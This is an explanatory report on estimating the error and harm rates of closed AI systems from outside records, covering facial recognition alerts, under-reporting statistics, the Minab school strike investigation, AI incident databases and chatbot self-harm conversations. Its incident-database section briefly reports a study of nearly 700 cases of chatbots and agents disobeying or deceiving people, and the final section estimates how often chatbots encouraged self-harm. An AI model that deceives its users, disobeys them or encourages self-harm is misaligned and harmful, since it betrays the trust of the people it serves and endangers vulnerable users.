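# Estimating error rates of closed AI systems from outside outcome data

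## What outsiders can and cannot see of a closed AI system

Police forces, welfare offices, hospitals, armies and technology companies use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, and often nobody outside the organisation can check how many of those decisions are wrong. A closed system is an AI deployment whose model, logs and test results outsiders cannot inspect. Some consequences of its decisions are still recorded elsewhere, as when a coroner registers a death, a tribunal hears an appeal, or a passer-by films a crash and posts the video. Outcome data are records, made or obtained outside the operator, of what happened to people or things after a system acted. Estimating a closed system's error rate from outside means using outcome data to infer how often the system errs or does harm.

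The algorithms used to decide visa and welfare applications are typical closed systems. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, describe them as highly secretive and note that operators mostly grant data access on their own terms. An outsider studying a benefits algorithm might find tribunal rulings, press reports and complaints to an ombudsman, but would not see how many claims the algorithm scored or which wrong refusals went uncontested, because the operator holds that data.

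### How this differs from querying a model

An analyst who works from outcome data has less access to an AI system than the auditors in most published audits, who choose inputs, feed them to the system and study its outputs. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access when the auditor can see nothing more, and consider it too little for a rigorous audit. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while outside-the-box access covers documentation, deployment details and the developer's own evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have at least that much.

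Above all, the analyst lacks a set of cases of their own choosing. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) suggests how useful such a set is. Its most restricted auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions and, for one model, needed 2,349 cases on average to judge whether the model treated groups alike. An auditor who also saw the raw scores behind the decisions needed 708, less than a third as many. Even the restricted auditor could reach a verdict, because it had a pool of cases and a decision for each. An analyst working from outcome data has no such pool. They learn of a case only because somebody was hurt, complained or happened to be watching, and only afterwards, whereas a black-box auditor can probe a system before it has harmed anyone.

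When a closed system faces the public, auditors can work around the lack of access by opening fake accounts, known as sock puppets, or by automatically collecting a platform's public pages. Zaccour and colleagues point out that most of these methods suit only user-facing systems, and that empirical audits of public-sector decision algorithms are rarer. Even the most limited access in their simulations consisted of aggregate statistics about the model's decisions, which the operator of a closed system does not release.

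### One system, several error rates

An error rate is the share of a system's decisions that are wrong. The definition is incomplete unless it specifies which decisions the denominator includes, because that choice can change the rate by a factor of several hundred.

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true cases, such as fraudsters or wanted persons. It flags 2,000 people, and 900 of those are true cases, so it has flagged 1,100 innocent people and missed 100 true cases.

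| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are wrong | 1,100 of 2,000 | 55% |
| Innocent people whom the system flags | 1,100 of 999,000 | about 0.11% |
| True cases that the system misses | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| All decisions that are wrong | 1,200 of 1,000,000 | 0.12% |

All four figures are correct. A person who has been flagged cares about the 55%, while an operator who wants to reassure the public will prefer the 0.11%. The last row is the least useful, because a system that flagged nobody would make only 1,000 errors and score 0.10%.

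Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist and alert officers to a likely match, produces the same spread in practice. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true and ten, or about 0.5%, were false. Yet POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, and the force cites the same figure in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, as a share of more than three million scanned faces. This follows the definition used by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which divides false alerts by the number of people who pass through the cameras' zone of recognition. The College suggests that this rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios, which would allow 3,000 false alerts over three million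 faces. The Met's cameras raised only 2,077 alerts, so the force would have met the guideline even if all of them had been false.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale at London's railway stations. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a trial and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The only alert was wrong, yet the false alert rate per face scanned was 0.0003%, the same as the Met's. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the police had scanned over 500,000 faces, still with one false match. The rate had fallen to about 0.0002% because more people had walked past the cameras.

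Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans and put the error rate at 0.00065%. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, adds that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the rate. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives the number of alerts as 292, which makes about 3.1% of them wrong. The Australian system's error rate was roughly twice the Met's per face and more than six times the Met's per alert. None of these counts includes people on the watchlist who walked by without an alert. To count them, somebody would have to send known faces past the cameras.

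Those figures are available because the operators published them. Each of the nine false alerts led to an encounter with an officer, but the Western Australian police commissioner, Col Blanch, said of them, "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint." An outsider who searched arrest records or complaint files for the system's mistakes would therefore have found none.

### From an error to a record

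An error has to get through several stages before an outsider can count it, and most errors drop out on the way. On average,

recorded harms = exposure × error rate × chance that an error does harm × recording probability

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the system could have done harm, counted in units such as miles, decisions or conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates exposure separately from harm and calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". The error rate in this equation is the number of errors divided by exposure. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, and it equals the error rate multiplied by the chance that an error does harm. Recording probability is the chance that a harm enters a given record.

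The middle of the chain resembles a formula from risk analysis. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the expected loss per decision into the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm, and the severity of the harm. Under the paper's assumptions, the second equals the probability that someone or something carries out the faulty output. A hospital can lower this probability without improving the model's accuracy by requiring a clinician to confirm each recommendation. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model, with the same error rate, and have very different harm rates. The formula also assumes that only failures do harm. Like the chain above, it leaves out cases such as an accurate face match that ends in an officer using too much force.

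Srivastava and Sah's main example also shows that a failure probability calculated backwards from such a product can mostly reflect the values assumed for the other factors. In 2012, a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 0.9 chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum possible loss of $500 million, which gives a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment. If they had assumed a maximum loss of $1 billion, the result would have been about 0.49.

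Recording probability is usually the link outsiders know least about, though other industries have estimated it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. The record drew on at least ten other systems besides the main one. There is nothing comparable for AI harms, and no reason to expect one figure to cover them all. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on three public repositories that rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. Such records favour sudden, legally visible and alarming events. When a child gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely anything a journalist or a court could report,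 so a low count of such cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

If a system makes one million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 20,000 errors. If one error in ten does harm, there are 2,000 harms, and if 5% of those enter the record, an outsider finds 100. The outsider would also find 100 if the system erred half as often and harms were twice as likely to enter the record. Varying the number of decisions or the share of errors that do harm gives other combinations that produce the same count.

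| Decisions | Error rate | Chance an error does harm | Harms | Recording probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 10% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 2% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

Outsiders cannot estimate an error rate from a count of recorded errors alone, because they don't know what share of errors was recorded. Statisticians have known this problem for decades from other under-reported events. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model, in which the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean λ, and each event is recorded with probability p. The recorded number then follows a Poisson distribution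 with mean λp, so the counts can reveal only the product of λ and p. No pattern in them can rule out a complete record, where p is 1. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) makes the same point about pairs of λ and p with the same product, and *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a version of it for incidents that residents report.

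Ten years of counts give a more precise estimate of λp than one year does, but they do not help separate λ from p. Background variables also help less than one might hope. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple case in which one known variable drove the number of events and another drove reporting. With 50 data points per trial and 5,000 trials, the 95% interval for the reporting effect always included zero, however strong they made the effect, so an analyst could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with the variable that drove it.

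When records are incomplete, the data fit many different true totals, so an analyst needs information from elsewhere to narrow them down. This may be a subset of cases where recording is known to be complete, or an independent estimate of the true total. Brennan and colleagues describe a study of tuberculosis in Brazil that took a prior estimate of overall reporting from World Health Organization figures and stressed how strongly its results depended on that estimate. Such an assumption is called an identifying assumption because it narrows the possible totals, but the data cannot test it. Sometimes an analyst can check the method where the truth is available, which is called calibration. Brennan and colleagues did this by treating hospital in-patient counts as the "reported" injuries and comparing their estimates with injury totals that they had held back.

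Without such help, a count still gives a lower bound on the true total. If all 100 records describe separate harms that the system actually caused, then it caused at least 100. If the analyst also knows that the system made one million decisions, the harm rate is at least 0.01%, and so is the error rate. The actual error rate in the first row of the table is 200 times that. Rough estimates of the recording probability and the chance that an error does harm narrow the range, but it remains wide. If the first is between 5% and 50% and the second between 5% and 20%, the 100 records imply between 200 and 2,000 harms and an error rate between 0.1% and 4%.

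### Harms with another cause

So far every record has counted as the system's doing. Some will not be. Attribution means deciding whether the AI, a person or something else caused a harm, and it adds a term to the equation:

recorded harms = (exposure × error rate × chance that an error does harm × recording probability) + recorded harms with other causes

The added term can be large even when few people complain without cause, because the system leaves so many people unharmed. In the example with 2,000 harms, 998,000 decisions harmed nobody. If one in ten thousand of the people in those cases blames the system for some other misfortune and files a complaint, that adds about 100 complaints, as many as the genuine ones. The analyst then finds about 200 records, only half of them genuine. The raw count is therefore not a reliable lower bound, because a system that caused only 100 harms, all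 of them recorded, could produce the same 200 records. People can also fail to blame the system for harms it did cause. A claimant who never learns that an algorithm scored the application will blame the clerk, and the harm will be missing from any list of AI harms.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) consider both how likely a harmed person is to report and how likely a report is to reflect real harm. They accept that reports alone cannot answer either question, so they aim only to compare groups. Suppose a group makes up 20% of loan applicants but 35% of those who complain of an unfair refusal, so that it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Part of that may come from a greater readiness to complain. But if the group files at most 25% more reports per actual harm than the population as a whole, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75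 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Most of what is unknown about reporting cancels out in this comparison. The result still depends heavily on the 25% assumption, and it is only a ratio, which would be the same whether the average applicant's risk of harm were 0.01% or 10%.

The comparison also requires each group's exposure, meaning its share of the people the system dealt with. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC quotes the force's view that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten would involve black people by chance about once in 18 times. If a fifth were black, this would happen less than once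 in ten thousand times.

### Four models for outside auditing

Four existing practices can help estimate parts of the chain. Open-source investigators use public material such as video, satellite images, posts and testimony to establish whether a recorded harm happened and, in part, who or what caused it. Incident databases, which are curated collections of reported AI harms taken mostly from news, provide the count on the left of the equation. Capture-recapture helps estimate the recording probability by using the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate a total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly combines several reporting systems to estimate the deaths that none of them reported. In arms-control verification, rival states agree to limited inspection of what they otherwise keep secret, and a similar arrangement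 could help establish exposure and the error rate, the links that the operator holds. None of these practices is dedicated to estimating the chance that an error does harm, because that chance depends on what people do with the system's output.

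## Open-source investigation: establishing that a harm happened

Investigating an air strike from outside poses much the same problem as studying a closed AI system. The military knows what it aimed at and why, but outsiders have to rely on the evidence that reaches them from the ground. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm in current wars, has published rules for using posts, videos and testimony to establish that an event happened. The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a hard test of such methods.

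Missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Investigators therefore had to work from abroad.

### Place, time and weapon

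Under Airwars' *Methodology*, researchers start by reading local-language news and social media every day and archiving every claim of civilian harm they find. They also keep relevant claims from militant propaganda, and label them. They then sort the claims into incidents. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), which covers Gaza, defines an incident as a moment and place at which, according to at least one source, an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. When nobody knows the exact time, researchers may group several deaths under one incident, so the number of incidents may differ from the number of strikes.

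Airwars records an exact location only if images show the strike there. A report that names a school is not enough, because the bomb may have landed next door. The school in Minab was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) compared satellite images over 13 years. In 2013, the school building stood inside the base's perimeter. By 2016, new walls separated it from the base, and it had three gates of its own. Later images showed painted playgrounds and people outside the entrances on school days. An image from 4 March 2026 showed the western half of the school in rubble and damage to at least 12 structures in the base.

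Dated images also narrow down the time of the strike. A satellite picture from 10:23 showed the school intact, and videos posted from 11:49 showed thick smoke. The provincial governor's time of 10:45 fits both but is probably about half an hour too early. Airwars (2026) cites an injured teacher who put the first explosion at about 11:16, and a mother who said that the school rang her at 11:08 and that her husband arrived at 11:20, as the missile hit.

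The best evidence about the weapon came from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, which released a video of a missile hitting the base. Bellingcat, an online research group, worked out where the camera had stood by comparing trees, buildings and walls in the footage with satellite imagery, as PolitiFact describes. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* places the camera that filmed one such video at an electricity substation south-east of the school. This kind of matching also helps to rule out fakes, because AI-generated war videos typically lack the details of a specific place unless it is already well known, according to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026).

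Amnesty identified the missile in Mehr's video as very likely a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile, based on its wings and fins. No other country fighting in the war is known to have Tomahawks, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that the navy fired them in southern Iran that day. However, the missile in the video hit the base, and Amnesty would not conclude that the same type had hit the school. Weapons experts at the Open Source Munitions Portal, a joint project of Airwars and Armament Research Services, later identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, though the photographs are weaker evidence of where the fragments fell.

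### Independent sources and duplicate names

Reports corroborate one another only if they do not share an origin. Amnesty, the Associated Press and *TIME* all quoted Shiva Amelirad, a representative of Iran's teachers' unions who lives abroad and was passing on what contacts had told her. An investigator who treated the three publications as independent sources would be counting one person's contacts three times. Datasets can also share sources. AOAV (Action on Armed Violence), a British charity that counts casualties from explosive weapons, uses some of Airwars' data, so agreement between their totals is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts.

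Investigators also have to avoid counting a victim twice. At Minab, Airwars' researchers rebuilt family trees from dozens of sources. They had at first listed an injured girl's brother and cousin as two unnamed deaths, and counted them only in the maximum death toll because they might already be on the list by name. In July 2026 the researchers learned the boys' names and found that both were already listed.

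The list may still contain duplicates. Its October 2026 version includes an eight-year-old called Amirali Jadavi and a boy of unknown age called Amir Ali Jadavi. In Persian, their surnames differ only by two swapped letters. The names of two seven-year-olds are almost as similar. Airwars' minimum of 157 deaths is one higher than the final toll of 156 that Minab's prosecutor announced in April, and such duplicates could explain the difference.

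### Grades and ranges

Airwars grades its confidence that each incident harmed civilians.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A warring party accepts responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and likely or confirmed military action nearby that day |
| Weak | A single source, though often with names or pictures |
| Contested | Sources blame different parties |
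| Discounted | The dead were probably combatants, another party was probably responsible, or the incident probably harmed no civilians |

A separate label covers who carried out the strike. It is "declared" if a warring party has said it did and "likely" if at least two sources name the same party. Minab is graded "fair" and "likely", although Airwars has named 157 victims and experts have identified the missile. The top grade, "confirmed", depends on an admission, so a count of only confirmed incidents would mostly measure how candid the military was.

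Airwars also records a minimum and a maximum number of deaths for each incident, based on the latest figure from each source. It counts missing people only if a source says they died, and it sets the civilian minimum at zero when sources dispute whether the dead were civilians. If five people die and one source calls them farmers while another calls them fighters, the civilian range is zero to five. AOAV instead uses the most detailed or most recent report and records a single number.

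For Minab, the range is 157 to 168 deaths. Iranian officials and state media reported 40 deaths within hours and 168 within days, before the prosecutor lowered the figure to 156. Airwars looked for separate sources for the names on the prosecutor's list, and its minimum still excludes two children named by only one source. The range reflects disagreement among sources and gaps in identification. It is not a statistical confidence interval, and it does not account for unreported deaths.

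### What the official inquiry added

By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had also found that the US struck the school, using a Tomahawk missile, The New York Times (2026) reported, citing officials and others familiar with the findings. Officers had set the target coordinates using outdated intelligence. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who prepared targets did not know. Outsiders could show from satellite images and the school's website that this information was available, but they could not have discovered that someone inside the system already had it.

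The Pentagon has not published its findings, although they had reached US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, by April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In May its commander, Admiral Bradley Cooper, told Congress that the school strike "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility. In September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the review blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, among other things, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). According to another Bloomberg report, summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the defence secretary's advisers were holding the findings back until after the elections of 3 November. On 20 October the secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the investigation was continuing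 and the results would come out in due time, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

The number of missiles that hit the school is still unconfirmed. Airwars records at least two, Iran's education ministry said three, and the Associated Press could not verify any number. Counts of the buildings hit also differ. The Associated Press found at least five and GBH seven, while Amnesty counted 13 damaged or destroyed, including the school. The missile and building counts need not conflict, since one missile can damage several buildings.

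### Outside totals against official ones

Added up over a whole campaign, outside counts have been far higher than official ones.

| Campaign | Outside count of civilians killed | Official count | Date of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US actions in Somalia since 2007 | 71–139 | 2 | February 2020 |
| US-led Coalition in Iraq and Syria since 2014 | 7,500–12,085 | 1,257 | January 2019 |
| US-led Coalition in Iraq and Syria since 2014 | At least 8,300 | 1,417 | September 2021 |

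The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* gives the Somali figures. The Conversation's *Syria and Iraq* gives the 2019 figures, which draw on both Airwars and AOAV. The last row comes from an Airwars study by Piper and Dyke (2021). By then the US had raised its Somali figure from two to five. Official counts rose in both campaigns but stayed well below the minimum estimates from outside groups.

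Military officials have objected that outside counts are unreliable. In 2017 General Stephen Townsend, then commander of the Coalition, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact" and strengthened Islamic State's hold on civilians. He said the Coalition assessed every allegation in detail. Researchers at the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School later examined 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that Airwars tracked 70 Coalition reviews and found that only seven went beyond an initial checklist, on which a single "no" made an allegation "non-credible".

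US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, interviewed no civilian witnesses for the 37 reports of civilian casualties it assessed between 2016 and 2019. A spokesman said it could not reach areas held by the militant group al-Shabaab and had other ways to assess claims. Airwars does not visit strike sites either, but military surveillance can also miss or misidentify people. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, Africa Command announced it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead.

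The military has a stronger case on attribution, because it knows which strikes were its own. Admiral Cooper said his staff had checked 39 incidents from a *New York Times* article about Iran and found that only Minab matched a US strike. Airwars reported that Africa Command also denied any US role in 21 events alleged in Somalia in 2019. Outsiders cannot test these denials without strike logs. Airwars' *Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019) notes that Coalition officials sometimes denied major incidents and admitted them months later.

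Part of the gap also comes from different ideas of who is a civilian. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the military treated men of fighting age as legitimate targets if it saw them with suspected militants in areas it classed as supportive of al-Shabaab. Outside groups that count deaths presume that people are civilians unless a source says otherwise. Airwars could therefore count some deaths as civilian that the military counts as militant.

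### From proven events to a rate

Even a perfectly verified list of harms does not give a harm rate. For Somalia, Airwars listed about 280 declared and alleged US actions, and graded civilian harm in 31 incidents as confirmed or fair. Dividing the two gives a harm rate of about 11%, but this assumes the other actions were harmless, when harm from many of them may have gone unreported. The total also includes alleged actions that may not have been American. If the 31 incidents and the 280 actions are all genuine, 11% is a lower bound.

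Piper and Dyke found at least 91,340 declared US strikes in the 20 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and between 22,679 and 48,308 civilian deaths, or roughly one death for every two to four strikes. This ratio does not show how often a strike kills civilians, because one strike like Minab adds as many deaths as 157 strikes that each kill one person.

To estimate how often strikes kill civilians, an investigator has to start from a set of strikes and find out what each one did. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did this in *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*. Between April 2016 and June 2017 they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State lost the territory. Their systematic sample covered 103 strikes in three areas: the town of Shura, the centre of Qayyarah, and Aden, a district of east Mosul. They looked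 for every strike in those areas, whether or not anyone had alleged harm, so they also found the strikes that killed no civilians. At each site they interviewed witnesses and looked for signs of a military target. They gave the Coalition the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 strikes.

About one in five of the Coalition strikes identified in the survey had killed civilians. That is 31 times the rate implied by the Coalition's own figures, which was 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. The survey's rate was also well above what allegations alone would suggest. By March 2019, Airwars had logged 2,790 alleged incidents in Iraq and Syria, against 33,921 strikes declared up to that January. Even if every allegation was true and involved a separate strike, the rate would be only about eight in 100.

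Chance cannot explain the gap between the survey and the official rate. If about 100 strikes had been chosen at random, a result of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%, far above the official rate of 0.6%. But Khan and Gopal did not choose their three areas at random from everywhere the Coalition bombed. All three were populated places that Islamic State had held, and strikes on open country would probably have killed civilians less often. The sample also left out west Mosul, where the fighting was heavier. The survey alone therefore cannot show that one in five of all 14,000 strikes, or 2,800, killed civilians. For both rates to be right, though, strikes in the three areas must have been about 31 times as likely to kill civilians as the average strike in Iraq.

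The survey could have missed strikes too. A bomb that did little damage and hurt nobody is easier to overlook than one that destroyed a family's house, and missing such strikes would make the rate too high. The rate would be too low if the survey missed deaths because the survivors had moved away. The two rates may also not be based on the same unit, because the Coalition could record several bombs dropped in roughly the same place as a single strike.

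Some of these strikes may have hit the targets the Coalition intended and killed civilians nearby, so the one-in-five figure is not an error rate.

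## Incident databases: what a count of reported harms means

The strike on the school in Minab is also Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of reported AI harms, because some reports implicated an AI-enabled targeting system. In Incident 1493, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly mistook a genuine photograph of the Minab victims' graveyard for one of another disaster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both among 148 new entries, and each adds one to the database's total.

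### How an event enters a database

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or social media post about an AI harm. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or came close to harming, people, property or the environment. A count of incidents can therefore include unproven allegations and near misses.

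The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026. It probably holds slightly fewer, because Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in May, when the numbering had reached 1,470. Its website names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total.

One person's research choices can therefore shape the counts. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-made videos around the country's election and worked backwards through local coverage. For the previous *AI Incident Roundup*, he had searched Balkan news sources and added misleading health advertisements from 2024. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms happen.

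The OECD runs a larger database that collects news automatically. The news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model first discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models also label each article separately, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges those that match.

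OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, twelve times the AIID's July figure. It had grown by about 25 entries a day since May. Many entries describe no harm. Mengesha and colleagues found that 37% of the entries in May were hazards, and a hazard can be just a warning. For example, an entry dated 2 December reports that Elon Musk had warned in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, and the monitor lists its harm type as "Physical (death)".

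The monitor also has many duplicates. Coverage of a lawsuit or an inquest can continue for years, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later ones are likely to start a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained, involving four harms.

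A harm enters either database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI played a part and records it, and the record then reaches a journalist or another reporter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal driverless-car collision, which passes these stages easily, with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Perhaps no single applicant can afford a court case, and the operator may replace the model before anyone has described the pattern, in which case both databases would miss the harm. The overlap between the databases can help estimate how many harms both missed, but they draw on much the same news, which makes the estimate less reliable.

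Incident databases' reliance on news also affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The paper links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products have hundreds of millions of users, so its high count could reflect heavy use, greater press attention or more harmful products.

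### What one entry counts

In March 2026 the OECD's monitor picked up news of a study that documented nearly 700 cases of chatbots and AI agents disobeying or deceiving people. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study as one incident. The entry links to 15 articles, seven of them from Greek outlets. The software labelled one article as a hazard, because nobody had reported direct harm, and the other 14 as incidents. The OECD also counts more than 2,500 AI-made or manipulated political posts in Brazil's 2026 elections as one incident.

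Human editors also have difficulty deciding what counts as one incident. The AIID has one incident for the more than 8,000 users whom Discord, a chat platform, wrongly banned, but two for a pair of delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters. It also treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, as one incident. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when that incident began or ended, and that each family's ordeal could count as a separate incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

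An analyst who wants a harm rate has to count harms in units that match the exposure. If the exposure is the number of accounts that Discord's system checked, the Discord entry contributes more than 8,000 harms. But converting entries into harms can be very imprecise. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the total number of victims in the AIID's 21 entries on deepfake investment scams against US residents in 2025, and the result was a range of 23 to 970,166.

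### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Even with consistent units, a rising count need not mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Leaving aside harms with other causes,

growth in recorded harms = growth in exposure × growth in harm per use × growth in recording probability

Suppose people use a chatbot three times as much as a year before, each use is half as likely to do harm, and each harm is twice as likely to make the news. The number of recorded harms triples, although the chatbot has become safer to use.

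The probability that an incident is recorded can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID counts in an index for insurers, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of extra attention.

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news removes some of the effect of media attention. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. But dividing by news coverage doesn't account for how much AI systems are used, and a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the incident share even if no system became safer.

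### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell more harmful systems from more widely used ones. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

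| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, as with mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | Combining proxies | Several partial sources together allow an estimate |
| 3 | Asking experts | Public figures do not support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstaining | Experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 |

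Incident databases usually provide only a lower bound on harm. The less certain of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result. Comparing the two trends then gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot establish either trend, the question is Unclassifiable. The labels describe only the direction of change, so total harm can grow on a Mitigating trajectory if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

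### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is US users seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user is physically harmed.

No source counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined proxies. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, using ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI platforms and the share of its users in the US. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Applying that rate to all US chatbot users gives about 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025.

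For the share of harmful responses, they used OpenAI's tests of successive models. They took 60% of responses to be undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
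| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 0.56 of its former level, or 0.57 using the rounded 1.7 divided by 3. The paper reports 0.55. Because exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, the trajectory is Mitigating, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by about 1.6 million.

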